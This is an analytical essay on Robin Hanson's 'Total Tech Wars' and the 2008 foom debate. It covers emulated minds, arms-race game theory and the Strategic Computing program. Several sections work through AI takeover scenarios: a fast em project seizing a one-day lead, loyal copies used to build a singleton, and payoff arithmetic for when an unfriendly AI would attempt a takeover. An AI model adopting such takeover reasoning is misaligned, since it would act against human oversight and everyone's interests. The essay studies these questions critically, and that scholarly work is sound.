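# Robin Hanson's "Total Tech Wars": how belief in a winner-take-all technology could cause conflict

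## The scenarios Hanson was answering

The economist Robin Hanson published the blog post "Total Tech Wars" on 29 November 2008. Hanson argues that people can turn almost any big new technology into a war by coming to believe that others already treat it as one. His main example is brain emulation, which means running a particular human mind on a computer. The post was part of a long public argument about how suddenly machine intelligence might arrive, and it responded to scenarios that three other people had put forward over the previous week.

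Hanson taught at George Mason University and was a research associate of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His chief opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both wrote for Overcoming Bias, which was then a group blog, according to the Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias*. Carl Shulman, who studied the long-run risks of AI, and James Miller, an economist at Smith College, joined the debate as guests. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and the participants' comments, where much of the sharpest argument took place.

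Foom, the word in the book's title, was Yudkowsky's name for a very fast, local rise in one AI's capability, over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. The AI would end up far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that humans would need decades to develop. Yudkowsky remarked that most critics rejected the speed, whereas Hanson rejected the word "local". Hanson could accept that the whole economy might start to grow much faster, but he doubted that one project would do so while everyone else stood still.

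An em, or brain emulation, is a computer model of one person's brain that thinks and works as that person would. According to a Gizmodo article on Hanson's ideas, a neuroscientist would make one by scanning a brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, modeling how each type of brain cell turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and combining the models into a working whole. That requires fast, cheap computers and scanners and good models of brain cells, according to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book Hanson later wrote about ems. Because an em is software, its owner can copy it, and can speed it up by running it on a faster machine. Most of the scenarios below depend on those two properties.

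"Singleton" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton need not be a tyranny. Yudkowsky's examples include a superintelligent AI with technology nobody else has, but also a federal world government with its own military.

### Rival projects and loyal copies

On 22 November Hanson posted "Emulations Go Foom", a long sketch of how ems (he still called them bots) might come to market. He reasoned that an em that costs more to run than a human earns would have little direct value, but exclusive rights to one that costs less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars. No investor would put a trillion dollars into a project with a 1 percent chance of success. Once a project with those odds cost less than a billion, dozens of groups would try, and most would fail within a decade. Then one group would produce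 an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative, and investors would pour money into the race. Since Hanson could not imagine many different ways of emulating a brain, he found it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

After that the main job would be to cut costs. Once ems became much cheaper than workers in some profession, the revenue would tempt some project to start selling them, even at the risk of leaking its secrets. Regulators and customers would need months or years to adjust. The first team with a working em might not be the first to sell one, and the first to sell might not be the first to make them really cheap. Somebody would get absurdly rich, and a leading nation might even dominate the world as much as Britain once did. But without a strong world government or a powerful cartel, Hanson saw no way for the leader to "take over the world", and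 he expected self-interest to restrain the rich and powerful from wanton destruction, as it always had.

Shulman replied in the comments that copying ems is itself a way to build a cartel. If the first project scanned and copied a few clever people who shared an ideology, it would have millions of workers who started out with the same aims, where before it had thousands of experts to hire.

He then described a state doing this. A country that controls a large share of the world's computing hardware develops emulation in a secret crash program modeled on the Manhattan Project. It scans only people chosen for their intelligence, expertise and loyalty. It tests the copies' loyalty exhaustively, destroying them if necessary, and regularly restores them from saved versions so that their values do not drift. Some copies control military robots and others watch the population, so the government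 no longer has to fear a revolt. Nuclear weapons deter foreign attack, as they do today. The remaining copies do research at a thousand or a million times human speed. With billions of person-years of skilled labor behind them, they build up their infrastructure in days and extend their control to the rest of the planet. The result is a singleton with the values of the national project.

Hanson replied that a business would decide whom to scan based on their sanity and earning power, and that such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He added that twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He granted that one could imagine how an economically powerful Stalin might run an em project, and suggested that everyone agree to avoid that.

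Shulman called the assumption that profit-seeking firms would run the projects "a big if". He argued that ems would push wages below what a human needs to live on, upset the military balance and force democracies either to deny them the vote or to hand them power. He doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood this would leave the leading firm in private hands. Leaders who were not Stalins, such as social democrats, libertarians or utilitarians, might do the same because they would see what was likely to happen if they held back. Shulman described that alternative with two of Hanson's own phrases, the "crack of a future dawn" (an em population that multiplies until its wages fall to near subsistence) and "burning the cosmic commons" (a race for the resources of space that wastes most of them). A state that shared its methods would also give others the chance to try the Stalinist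 version. Shulman developed the idea of cohesive copies in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), where he argued that evolutionary pressures would favor groups of related ems willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. He thought such groups could threaten human values but could also help solve global coordination problems.

### The "crazy paranoid rant"

The exchange then turned bad-tempered. Hanson read Shulman as claiming that a leading power would find it in its interest to kill everyone else, and compared him to Dr. Strangelove, the deranged nuclear strategist in Stanley Kubrick's film. Shulman said that Hanson had misread him and that he had been answering the claim about self-interest. He argued that selfish rulers usually spare outsiders because they can trade with them or tax them, and that this reason disappears once the outsiders' labor is worth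 less than their upkeep. He expected most leaders to disarm the rest of humanity and consolidate power, killing only when necessary to stop rivals from gaining similar capabilities.

Hanson had asked whether any social scientist found this remotely plausible. Miller said yes and gave the example of an island with ten people and limited food, where any one of them might live longest by killing the other nine.

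Hanson then wrote a parody, which he called a "crazy paranoid rant", and asked Shulman to consider it. Its speaker warns that "they" are wholly dedicated to ruling everything and only pretend to be peaceful. Any advantage we let them have will grow, so we must never concede anything, and we can tolerate no conflict on our own side because they have none on theirs. Hanson summarized Shulman's position as the claim that peace is impossible because everyone will assume that everyone else sees a total war, in which the enemy wants complete victory, and will therefore fight one. He replied that war was rare and becoming rarer, and asked Shulman to imagine instead the choices of people who thought the chance of war was low. Miller said this reminded him of Neville Chamberlain.

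Shulman rejected the caricature that he thought peace was impossible. He had said there were two ways out of an unstable arms race over a winner-take-all technology, "treaties backed by inspection" or trust in the leading developer's motives, and he preferred treaties. He did expect states to be less peaceful when they had no material interest in peace, and to disarm all others if they could do so safely. He gave these tendencies as the reason to make the development of ems transparent and coordinated. The speaker in Hanson's parody would not have proposed such measures to prevent conflict.

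Hanson still did not accept the premise. He answered that ems are no more inherently winner-take-all than almost any technology that displaces competitors by being cheaper, and that they are nothing like nuclear weapons, which are good only for war. He thought Shulman's points about human extinction were relevant only if one had already imagined a war.

Hanson made the same complaint the same day under "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", the post in which Shulman set out in more detail how a lead could reinforce itself. Hanson wrote that Shulman seemed to assume groups would build up a war chest because they expected to fight. He added that wars often result when people expect and plan for them. Shulman replied that he knew the economics, including the literature on "self-fulfilling prophecies in arms races". Both men therefore agreed that expectations can cause a conflict, but they disagreed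 about whether ems would give governments good reason to expect one.

### Miller's prisoner's dilemma

Miller's own post of 22 November, "Billion Dollar Bots", describes a different path to a race. He supposed that the first em would need hugely expensive hardware and run poorly. A group with $300 million could rent off-peak computing power instead of buying a computer. If it needed only a thousand hours to prove its point, it could rent roughly $3 billion worth of machines. Even then, the em might take ten seconds to think what a human thinks in one, and it would bring its makers little besides fame. But because computing power was getting steadily cheaper, everyone would start to expect affordable ems within their lifetimes, years before ems mattered to the economy.

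Miller thought that governments would then spend trillions, and that the American and Chinese militaries might fall into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that both dislike. Both would prefer that everyone go slowly enough to ensure friendliness, the debate's word for machine minds having goals that are good for people. Yet each would do better to hurry and take huge chances, whatever the other did. Miller hoped for an American lead so large that China would not bother to race and the American military would feel able to take its time, but given China's growth rate, he doubted this would happen.

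Hanson commented that Miller, like the others, was assuming that people would assume they were in a total war. He wrote that there "need not be a 'race' to 'win'" and that he supposed he would have to post on this soon. Miller suggested that Hanson ask in that post what the mathematician John von Neumann would do, since von Neumann had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union.

The complaint fits Miller less well than it fits Shulman. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither side has to believe anything sinister about the other, because each does better by hurrying whatever the other does. Miller does take for granted that coming first is worth enormous risks and that coming second is terrible. If the loser could buy or copy good ems a year later, as Hanson expected, much of the dilemma would go away.

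### Obedient ems

The next day, in "'Evicting' Brain Emulations", Shulman argued that Hanson's peaceful scenario could itself lead to a singleton. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer named Alice, living on one of Google's server farms and skilled in a particular programming language. When a new language arrives, copies of a man named Bob offer to do the work for less, and Google prepares to evict the Alices from their hardware, which for them means death. The Alices might revolt, and other ems might join them, since most can expect the same treatment soon. For human investors to keep their wealth in such a world, somebody must have found reliable ways to make ems obey, and a government could use those same methods to create a singleton.

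Hanson answered on 24 November with "When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap". He pointed out that people with ordinary personalities have accepted mass slavery, starvation and the killing of the unproductive old in many poor cultures, most of them not totalitarian. He added that owners of em hardware could install devices to track and disable it, or avoid training ems with a history of revolt. He did not think any of this would lead to a world government. Shulman asked what probability he would give to a secret state project with a six-month lead using such methods to take control. Hanson gave no figure. He said that repossessing bodies and checking work histories were not remotely enough for a totalitarian world regime, and that Shulman would have to supply a model of how one led to the other. Shulman said he had one but would need several posts to explain it.

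### The one-day lead

Yudkowsky's "Total Nano Domination" (27 November) contains the scenario that Hanson put first in his reply. It assumes a world that already has mature molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, including extremely fast computers. Many countries are racing to make ems, and some share part of their results. One team gets there a day before the others, with ems just sane enough to start fixing their own problems. Its rivals' ems still have seizures and memory faults.

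They run at 10,000 times human speed, so an hour gives them about a year of work, which they use to reach 100,000 times human speed. The second hour gives them more than ten years of work. By the end of it, they run at a million times human speed and are ready to start improving their intelligence. Even if they never got any faster, the remaining 22 hours of their lead would give them about 2,500 years of thinking.

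The team could publish its methods and let everyone catch up. But it would have to trust that none of its partners was hiding a way to run ems ten times faster still, and an advantage that large could compound within the first day.

The scenario depends on the order in which the technologies arrive. Yudkowsky noted that if ems came before the fast computers, the first good ones might run at a hundredth of human speed and give nobody a special advantage. He also wrote that he didn't "really believe in any of this". He expected that in a world with such powerful computers, someone would use them to force an AI with harmful goals into existence, and the world would end soon after.

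Yudkowsky told the story to make a more general claim, that races become less stable as a technology takes in more of its own supply chain. Today, a laboratory's 50 percent improvement to a battery is only news, because somebody still has to build the factories. If nanotechnology could rebuild everything at once, the same news could set off a military crisis within minutes. Suppose instead that ems already run at 10,000 times human speed, and one state makes its ems think 50 percent faster, 50 minutes before anyone else can. Its researchers gain an extra half year on everyone else, and may well spend it finding the next improvement. Yudkowsky said that such a world would need stabilizing forces that ours has so far managed without, but he did not say that it must destroy itself. He observed that the Victorians would have expected nuclear missiles to kill us all long ago.

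Hanson commented that Yudkowsky finally seemed to be explaining his core argument. The same day, Hanson posted extracts from his old essay on why futurists overrate self-sufficiency, and promised to be more direct in his next post.

That next post, "Total Tech Wars", begins with quotations from Yudkowsky and Shulman. Hanson quoted Yudkowsky on the one-day lead, the hourly jumps in speed and the worry about partners who hold something back. He joined together several passages from Shulman, covering the presidents who would nationalize the leading firm, the well-meaning ideologues who would run the project because they feared the alternative, the state that could disarm the world's dictatorships, and the argument that methods for controlling ems would also serve to build a singleton. He left out Yudkowsky's statement that he did not believe his own scenario and Shulman's preference for inspected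 treaties. Both men look more resigned to a fight in these extracts than they did in the debate.

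## How a technology becomes a total war in Hanson's argument

Hanson first observes that new technologies usually make the world richer, but some people gain more than others and a few end up worse off. Inventors may own patents, the technology may suit some kinds of capital better than others, and people who foresee it can invest early. So people can describe any new technology as a race or a war between opponents.

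People can describe any conflict as a total war. Suppose one side believes, rightly or wrongly, that the other is committed to total victory, that surrender is unacceptable and that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Like the speaker in Hanson's parody, it may conclude that it must never cooperate with the enemy, must not tolerate much dissent or luxury at home, and must put all its resources into growth or fighting.

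Hanson calls total war a self-fulfilling prophecy and writes that it "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". Nobody has to strike first. Hanson says the best strategy in such a war may be to grow quietly, or to wait while others wear the enemy down, and to turn wealth into military power only at the end. This makes the belief hard to disprove, because a peaceful rival investing in its economy looks much like one saving up for a final attack.

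A total tech war combines these ideas. One side comes to see a technology as a crucial battle with the other. It believes it must develop the technology first and stay ahead, share nothing, and allow little argument at home about how to proceed.

### When belief is enough

An invented game, not from Hanson's post, shows how such a belief could be self-fulfilling. Two powers each choose to trade with the other or fight. The table gives the payoff to one of them.

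| | Rival trades | Rival fights |
|---|---|---|
| Trade | 10 | 0 |
| Fight | 8 | 2 |

A power should trade if it is sure its rival will trade, since it gets 10 rather than 8, and fight if it is sure its rival will fight, since it gets 2 rather than 0. If it thinks the rival will fight with probability p, trading yields 10(1 − p) on average and fighting yields 8(1 − p) + 2p, so fighting is better once p exceeds one half. Two powers that each think the other is 60 percent likely to fight will both fight, and each will take the result as proof that it was right. If each had thought the chance was 40 percent, they would have traded and got 10 each instead of 2.

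"Exactly when" is a stronger claim than this. If only one power expects a fight, it attacks a rival that is still trading. The rival will fight back once it notices, so one side's belief can spread, as Hanson thought. But belief decides the outcome only when the payoffs fall between two extremes. If a lone fighter gets 12 instead of 8, the game becomes Miller's prisoner's dilemma. Each power then does better by fighting, whatever its rival does, so they go to war even if both expected peace. If instead the victim of an attack keeps 3, each power does better by trading, whatever its rival does, so even one that expects an attack has no reason to fight.

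One could defend Hanson's sentence as a definition, by which a group is in a total war whenever it thinks it is. But then we couldn't use it to predict whether anyone else will join in. It also wouldn't settle which payoffs ems would create, the question Hanson and Shulman were arguing about.

War can also come when nobody is confident that the enemy wants total victory. In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) study a similar game in which each leader knows how reluctant he is to attack but not how reluctant the other is. A few leaders are so willing that they would attack anyone. Slightly more reluctant leaders attack because they might be facing one of those few, which gives leaders who are more reluctant still a reason to attack, and so on.

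In an example of their model with invented numbers, leaders' losses from attacking are spread evenly from 0 to 10. Attacking a peaceful rival also brings a gain of 1, while staying peaceful when the rival attacks brings a loss of 12. Only 10 percent of leaders would attack a rival they knew to be peaceful. Fear of that 10 percent raises the share of attackers to 21 percent, fear of the 21 percent raises it to 33, and it then climbs to 46, 61, 77 and 95 percent until everyone attacks. If the losses from attacking run up to 20 instead, some leaders would stay peaceful even under attack, and the share of attackers levels off at about 11 percent.

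Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, had already proved that an arms race can be certain even when true aggressors are extremely rare, provided that each side is uncertain enough about the other's payoffs. This supports Hanson's general case, since fear alone can start an arms race. But his account of the belief is too narrow, because the danger depends on whether the rival will fight, and a frightened rival who would prefer peace is just as dangerous as a fanatic.

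### Why the side that is behind may welcome the gamble

Hanson also argued that whoever is behind in an existing rivalry would look forward to a big technological change, because the transition adds variance, which makes the outcome less predictable. Suppose a country trails its rival by 10 points, and luck then shifts the gap by a normally distributed amount. If the standard deviation is 5, the country needs luck two standard deviations above average to overtake, which has about a 2 percent chance. If the standard deviation is 20, it needs only half a standard deviation, and its chance rises to about 31 percent. The leader's chance of staying ahead falls from 98 percent to 69 percent. In Hanson's words, the prospect of such a change therefore brings "hope to underdogs, and fear to overdogs", and more of both when the technology is bigger.

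The argument assumes that the technology makes the outcome more random without increasing the leader's advantage. That may be wrong if the leading country is also best placed to build the technology, as in Shulman's story of a state that controls much of the world's computing hardware. If the gap grows from 10 to 40 while the standard deviation rises to 20, the weaker side's chance of winning is back to about 2 percent.

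Hanson called brain emulation the largest disruption he could foresee that was more likely than not to happen. How disruptive it was would depend on which part of the technology came last. If scanning and cell models were ready well before computers became cheap, emulated minds ("ems") would displace human workers gradually as computing costs fell. But if cell modeling came last, and running an em already cost far less than a human wage, the group that made the final breakthrough could suddenly become enormously rich.

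Hanson conceded that in this second case, if the winning group saw itself in a total war, it might refuse to cooperate and try to turn its breakthrough into an overwhelming military advantage. Anyone with enough reason to think that powerful others saw things this way might have to do the same. But he still denied, as he had to Shulman, that ems inherently cause total war. He argued that anyone who did not think all big technologies lead to total war had to explain why this one was different.

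Hanson added that people could also see a war between a new kind of being and everyone else. They might try to stop the new beings from arriving, or make them "friendly" slaves with no ability or wish to fight. The quotation marks around "friendly" look like a dig at Yudkowsky, who aimed to build what he called Friendly AI.

### What to say about it

Hanson's preferred future also depends on expectations. He wrote that most conflicts in modern societies take place within systems of peace and property, and that local winners rarely hurt others much by spending their gains. He hoped that em firms would seek profits for their shareholders and allow themselves to become dependent on one another because they expected other firms to do the same. This corresponds to the outcome in the game above in which both sides get 10.

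Hanson worried that "sloppy discussion" of a total tech war could create one. He advised people to stay open to evidence that powerful groups will treat a technology as total war, but not to take mere discussion of the possibility as strong evidence. He also advised against discussing it in a way that others could reasonably take as strong evidence of the speaker's own plans.

Yudkowsky suspected a taboo and asked Hanson to imagine an AI with harmful goals that alone possessed nanotechnology. Sharing and trading might be worth 10 units to it, and taking over the universe 1,000. He asked whether Hanson agreed that it would take over, or whether this was "true but forbidden to speak". Hanson replied that he was "not suggesting forbidding speaking of anything". He said that an AI that saw itself in a total war would of course fight, but that Yudkowsky had not yet defined "unfriendly". With the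 payoffs in Yudkowsky's example, the AI would take over however peaceful it believed everyone else to be, and careful language would not change its choice.

Among humans, talk can make both sides of a conflict more aggressive. Baliga and Sjöström model an extremist who knows how aggressive his own country's leader is and always wants that leader to attack. He makes a provocative statement only when it will tip the leader into attacking. The rival understands this and becomes more aggressive too, so neither side can safely ignore the statement. Their real example is Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in September 2000, which helped spark the Second Intifada. The model supports Hanson's worry, but the extremist has power because of what he knows about his leader, and two bloggers guessing what a future president might do would have much less.

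The same model gives a more hopeful result when the rivals talk to each other directly. Claims to be peaceful would be worthless if every leader made them, including the most aggressive, but Baliga and Sjöström found that moderately tough leaders do better to send a hawkish message. These leaders care most about matching the other side's choice, and the hawkish message settles what both will do. The leaders who exchange peaceful messages are therefore mostly sincere, so they can risk trusting each other. If true aggressors are rare, the chance of conflict drops from certainty to almost zero.

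Baliga and Sjöström warned in their earlier paper that such reassuring talk does not help if leaders see a large advantage in striking first. It may therefore not work for a technology that really is winner-take-all, where reassurance would be most valuable. The warning also suggests that governments would need the inspected treaties that Shulman wanted, which they can hardly negotiate without discussing their fears. Hanson's advice allows for this, since he objected only to careless discussion, but he did not say how to tell careless discussion from careful discussion.

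### The graveyard of technology races

Hanson ended the post by arguing that people are too quick to see technologies as wars. He wrote of a "vast graveyard" of wasteful government projects that officials had justified by saying their region must win some race. He said governments guess badly which races they can win and overestimate both the advantage of coming first and the harm when others dominate a technology.

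He supported this with a psychological argument from "Abstract/Distant Future Bias", a 26 November post reproduced in Arjun Panickssery's collection *Our Thinking*. An article in *Science* had reviewed evidence that people think more abstractly about things that are distant in time, space or social connection. They describe outsiders as having more stable traits and take bigger gambles when deciding about the far future. Students were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory when the experiment was further off. Hanson inferred that we seem "primed" to see history as a march toward a global conflict with a united and alien "them". The experiments were about matters such as attending a guest lecture, so the step to global conflict is his own. He added that a bias toward seeing things a certain way "doesn't mean they aren't that way".

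"Total Tech Wars" does not name any of the projects in the graveyard, but one candidate is the American response to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort begun in the early 1980s to build computers that could reason with knowledge. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States would fall behind without a similar effort of its own. The AI pioneer John McCarthy (1983), in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck*, complained that people were talking as if the two computer industries were in a "battle to the death" that only one could survive. McCarthy had visited the project, which then had about 40 engineers, and learned that nobody was working on common sense, one of its goals.

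The alarm worked very well in Washington. Roland and Shiman (2002) tell the story in *Strategic Computing*, a history that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, commissioned and then stopped funding. Feigenbaum told a House committee that the era of reasoning machines was inevitable. A leading staff member of another committee told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the Japanese were "invading our microelectronics industry" and urged him to spend substantially more than the $50 million he had asked for. Cooper and his colleagues had visited Japan and thought the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path, but they used the threat anyway. Cooper later said that they had "trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies".

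Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the resulting program, Strategic Computing. Private firms responded too, and the largest American research consortium, MCC, had 21 members by 1985 and an annual budget of nearly $70 million. *Project START*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, also describes the ESPRIT program in Europe and the Alvey program in Britain as responses to Japan.

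The threat largely failed to appear. By June 1992 Japan had spent $400 million, missed many of its goals and offered the software free to anyone who wanted it, according to the *New York Times* report that Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade, but Roland and Shiman give Strategic Computing only part of the credit. Strategic Computing never produced the machine intelligence it promised, and its most disappointing work was on computer vision and expert systems (programs that apply specialists' knowledge). But its speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded their goals, and some people said that the use of one logistics program in the 1991 Gulf War repaid all the AI spending.

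So the case fits Hanson's claim that governments overrate a rival's technology, though "wasteful" is too harsh. It cannot show whether governments overestimate the harm of losing, because the United States did not lose. A single well-known disappointment is also weak evidence of how often races are worth running.

The case fits less well with the idea that a total war exists as soon as people believe in it. The language of war led to research budgets and a relaxation of antitrust law, but the two countries stayed at peace. Perhaps few people believed the language. Cooper did not, and he used it because Congress would pay for it. Hanson blamed bad judgment, but incentives can lead people with good judgment to exaggerate in the same way.

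More recent work on weapons supports both explanations. In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, Lin (2026) attributes this optimism to cognitive biases and the American military's "can-do" culture, but also to rivalry between the services and program managers who misrepresent their projects to win resources. In *New Tech, Old Traps*, a Texas National Security Review interview about the article, he describes the "fallacy of the last move", the belief that one breakthrough can bring a permanent advantage. Lin thinks this belief appeals to planners because it lets them stop worrying about the problem. He hears the same talk of decisive advantage about AI, though he expects AI to matter mainly by coordinating other weapons.

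### Is writing a program a declaration of war?

The phrase "total tech war" annoyed Yudkowsky. He replied that he called such scenarios "winner take all" and would never have chosen Hanson's term. He thought it was so combative that it "might spark violence even in the near term". He also thought it was inaccurate, because one group can win everything without any military conflict. He had tried to prevent fights between well-meaning projects with a proposal called Coherent Extrapolated Volition, under which an AI would act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought more clearly. Projects that agreed on this would not have to fight over whether to build a libertarian AI or a social democratic one.

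Hanson did not accept the distinction, answering that if everything is at stake, "it doesn't really matter if they shoot you or just starve you to death". He repeated that anything can look winner-take-all if people expect others to see it that way. In his view, someone who thought AI far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology therefore needed an argument that did not rely on this effect. Yudkowsky had begun one by sorting technologies by whether sharing could stop a leader from pulling away, but Hanson was still waiting for the rest of the argument.

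The next day, in "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky defined a winner-take-all technology as one that tends to give some local group or machine the option of becoming a singleton. The definition does not imply that anyone will take the option or use it to hurt people, and he held that some possible minds would take control and then leave everyone free. He was puzzled that Hanson disliked the idea of a singleton so much, because Yudkowsky himself thought that preventing horrors such as the mass torture of captive minds would require some worldwide rules. Hanson replied that we would not obviously reject a singleton if we could choose the kind, but he was wary of the total war that might be needed to create one.

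Yudkowsky had also asked what Hanson would do if he became convinced that one project could leap ahead. Hanson said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight. Yudkowsky objected that he had asked about a jump in capability, not a war, and that someone who came to believe in such jumps would surely first ask how to avoid a war over them.

Hanson's concern was that telling the world you are building an AI and plan for it to take over "sounds to me like a declaration of total war". He conceded that other projects might leave the builder no choice, and that he might even join the builder's coalition if Yudkowsky's assumptions were true.

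Yudkowsky answered by going through Hanson's definition. He asked whether he believed that the world was committed to total victory over him, and whether he refused to cooperate with it. He said that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket, and that he favored both dissent and luxury. He also asked how "writing my computer program" could be a declaration of war when the project had not yet involved stabbing anybody.

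Yudkowsky was right about the definition. Hanson had described total war as a set of beliefs about an enemy, and a programmer can plan for an AI to take control without holding any of them. Hanson mostly did not contest this, saying that he was not very interested in which English words fit best. He replied that a human stepping on an ant may hardly be trying, but it might seem like total war to the ant. A human who showed that he meant to squash the ant, and who badly underestimated its ability to respond, "could be in for a world of hurt". If new AIs could not take over easily, projects that announced plans for them to do so could still cause "serious and harmful conflict".

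This argument is better than the one about the label because it depends on what rivals believe, not on what the builder feels. A government that hears of a planned takeover has to guess whether the project can succeed and whose interests the AI would serve. If it guesses wrong, it may attack a harmless or well-meant project. The danger remains even if the takeover would work, because rivals who believe the announcement then have more reason to stop the project before it is finished. Yudkowsky's good intentions would help only if those rivals could check them.

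## Could one project really win everything?

If Yudkowsky was right about AI, one side could end up with everything even if nobody believed in a war. In his first reply to "Total Tech Wars", he wrote that these technologies are winner-take-all "without special effort". He thought people could end up in that scenario without making a mistake, and he was not sure they could get out of it even if they tried.

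Yudkowsky described three possible landscapes. In a smooth one, nobody can win everything, even if developers keep their discoveries to themselves. In a steep one, a developer who doesn't share can dominate the rest by compounding its gains, but if everyone shares, the leader controls only a small part of the progress. In a landscape with cliffs, sharing may not help. One further discovery can give a participant the option of taking over, or a participant can leave the sharing agreement and add private advances to everyone else's open progress. Yudkowsky said that prophecies could be self-fulfilling only in the steep landscape. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged there, but he placed AI in the landscape with cliffs.

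In the trade-or-fight game, when a lone attacker gets 8, the outcome depends on what each power expects the other to do, as in the steep landscape. In the harsher version, where a lone attacker gets 12, fighting is better by exactly 2 no matter how likely the rival is to fight, so reassuring the two powers about each other does not change their best choice.

But Yudkowsky was wrong to confine self-fulfilling prophecies to the steep landscape. Leaders act on the payoffs they think they face. If the landscape is smooth but they believe that whoever gets ahead first will win everything, they may still fight to be first. Their belief would then cause the war they expected, even though nobody would win everything.

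People can also change the payoffs. Yudkowsky mentioned binding agreements, enforced by examining source code or by continuous monitoring. On 5 December, in "Friendly Projects vs. Products", Hanson suggested that rival projects buy shares in each other. He got the idea from Imperial, a board game in which the players are bankers who lend to the nations fighting the First World War. A player whose nation is threatened can fight or buy control of the attacker.

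Suppose each power in the harsher game owns 20 percent of the other. A lone attacker keeps 80 percent of its 12, or 9.6, which is less than the 10 it would get from trading. Its victim gets the other 2.4, which is more than the 2 it would get by fighting back. Trading is now better whatever the rival does, as it is with any holding between one sixth and one half. But a winner who really could dominate everyone might refuse to honor the shares.

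### When a takeover is worth the risk

Yudkowsky's example of an AI that gets 10 units from trade and 1,000 from taking over the universe leaves out the chance of failure. If a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing, attempting a takeover is better than trading when the chance of success exceeds 1 percent. If the AI loses 1,000 units by failing, the chance has to exceed 50.5 percent. Yudkowsky could reply that his AI is almost sure to succeed because it alone has nanotechnology, but then his argument depends mostly on that lead, and he still has to explain how the AI got it.

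The AI's attitude to risk matters too. Shulman argued that evolution would favor creatures that value a 1 percent chance of controlling all the accessible resources as much as a guaranteed 1 percent share. In "Evolved Desires", Hanson answered that when success comes from many gains multiplied together, evolution favors creatures that care about the logarithm of their resources at each step. Such creatures value going from 10 to 100 units of resources as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

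Suppose a failed takeover leaves the AI with 1 unit. An AI that maximizes its expected resources will attempt the takeover if its chance of success is above 0.9 percent, while one with logarithmic preferences needs a chance above one third. Hanson added that a creature could treat the gamble as a one-off only if it was confident that this was the last such conflict. Yudkowsky accepted the logarithmic rule for repeated gambles of this kind but doubted that evolution would make creatures value final outcomes that way. The argument is also about evolved creatures, and programmers could give an AI quite different preferences.

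### How a lead might feed itself

Shulman's "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff" gives the clearest account of how a lead could grow. He let s stand for the knowledge a project has built up, measured in researcher-years spent improving its ems. The project has an amount of hardware h, and each unit of hardware can run e emulated researchers. Knowledge therefore grows at the rate

ds/dt = h · e(s),

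where e depends on s because better designs let more researchers run on the same machines.

If e stays constant, knowledge grows linearly. If e = ks, where k is a constant, knowledge grows exponentially at the rate hk. Ten times the hardware then means ten times the growth rate. If a project's knowledge doubles in a year, the same project with ten times the hardware would double its knowledge about every five weeks. After a year it would have 1,024 times the knowledge it started with, while a rival with the original hardware would have twice what it started with.

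The result depends heavily on how e responds to knowledge. If e grows only with the square root of s, and the smaller project again doubles its knowledge in the first year, the larger project ends the year with about 26 times its starting knowledge. Each unit of its hardware then runs about 3.6 times as many researchers as its rival's, compared with 512 times in the exponential case. In Shulman's equation, extra hardware makes a project go through the same history faster, but it can't turn diminishing returns into explosive growth.

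Shulman expected good returns, because a few thousand people would still be making substantial progress when ems became cheaper than human engineers, and millions of emulated experts should make much more. A government could give the project a large part of the country's server farms. A private firm could raise money by selling music, games and books online without revealing who had made them, or it could secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives.

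Hanson called this "a basic economic confusion". A firm that makes good ems earns profits, but anyone else with money can invest in research too. When Yudkowsky said that the firm with the cheapest ems would get the cheapest research, Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, the value of what one gives up. If an em costs $10 an hour to run but could be rented out for $50 an hour, using it for research costs the firm $50 an hour. Hanson added that if buying from oneself at cost were such an advantage, firms would join huge cooperatives to do it, but real conglomerates usually work better when split into smaller pieces.

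Hanson's point is strongest when hardware is scarce and the leader rents its ems to anyone. A rival can then hire the same researchers for the same $50. But if there is spare hardware, the leader can rent out one copy and run another for its own use for $10. If the leader keeps its ems to itself, rivals cannot hire them at any price.

Shulman answered that he meant a project that alone knew how to make cost-effective ems. Such a project would get a far higher return on research spending than anyone else. Selling early could end that monopoly, because others would copy the design, so even a firm that cared only about profit would do well to wait and improve its product. Miller objected that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow all the money it needed. Shulman replied that this would require secure contracts and property rights, and that lenders could not force a borrower to repay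 them once it had become powerful enough to ignore the courts.

### Why Hanson expected small leads

Hanson thought that knowledge would leak. He argued that humans got far ahead of chimpanzees because chimpanzees could not copy improvements in human brains. Farmers and industrialists could copy one another, so the first ones gained much smaller leads. Shulman replied that companies and armies often keep technical secrets for months or longer. He said the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists supported communism, but that its security against the Nazis worked better. Hanson answered that he had claimed only that human projects leak much more than humans did to chimpanzees, not that people can't keep secrets.

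A lead of a few months matters only if growth is fast. In "Stuck In Throat" (30 November), Hanson wrote that such fast growth was the hardest part of Yudkowsky's view to believe. An AI that doubled its abilities in an hour would improve far faster than past trends suggested or than most AI researchers he had talked to expected, and other teams would have no time to catch up or react. He also doubted whether a single measure of "smarts" could describe very different AIs. He asked whether an AI's makers could slow its growth near human level to examine its goals, and whether fast ems could keep track of it.

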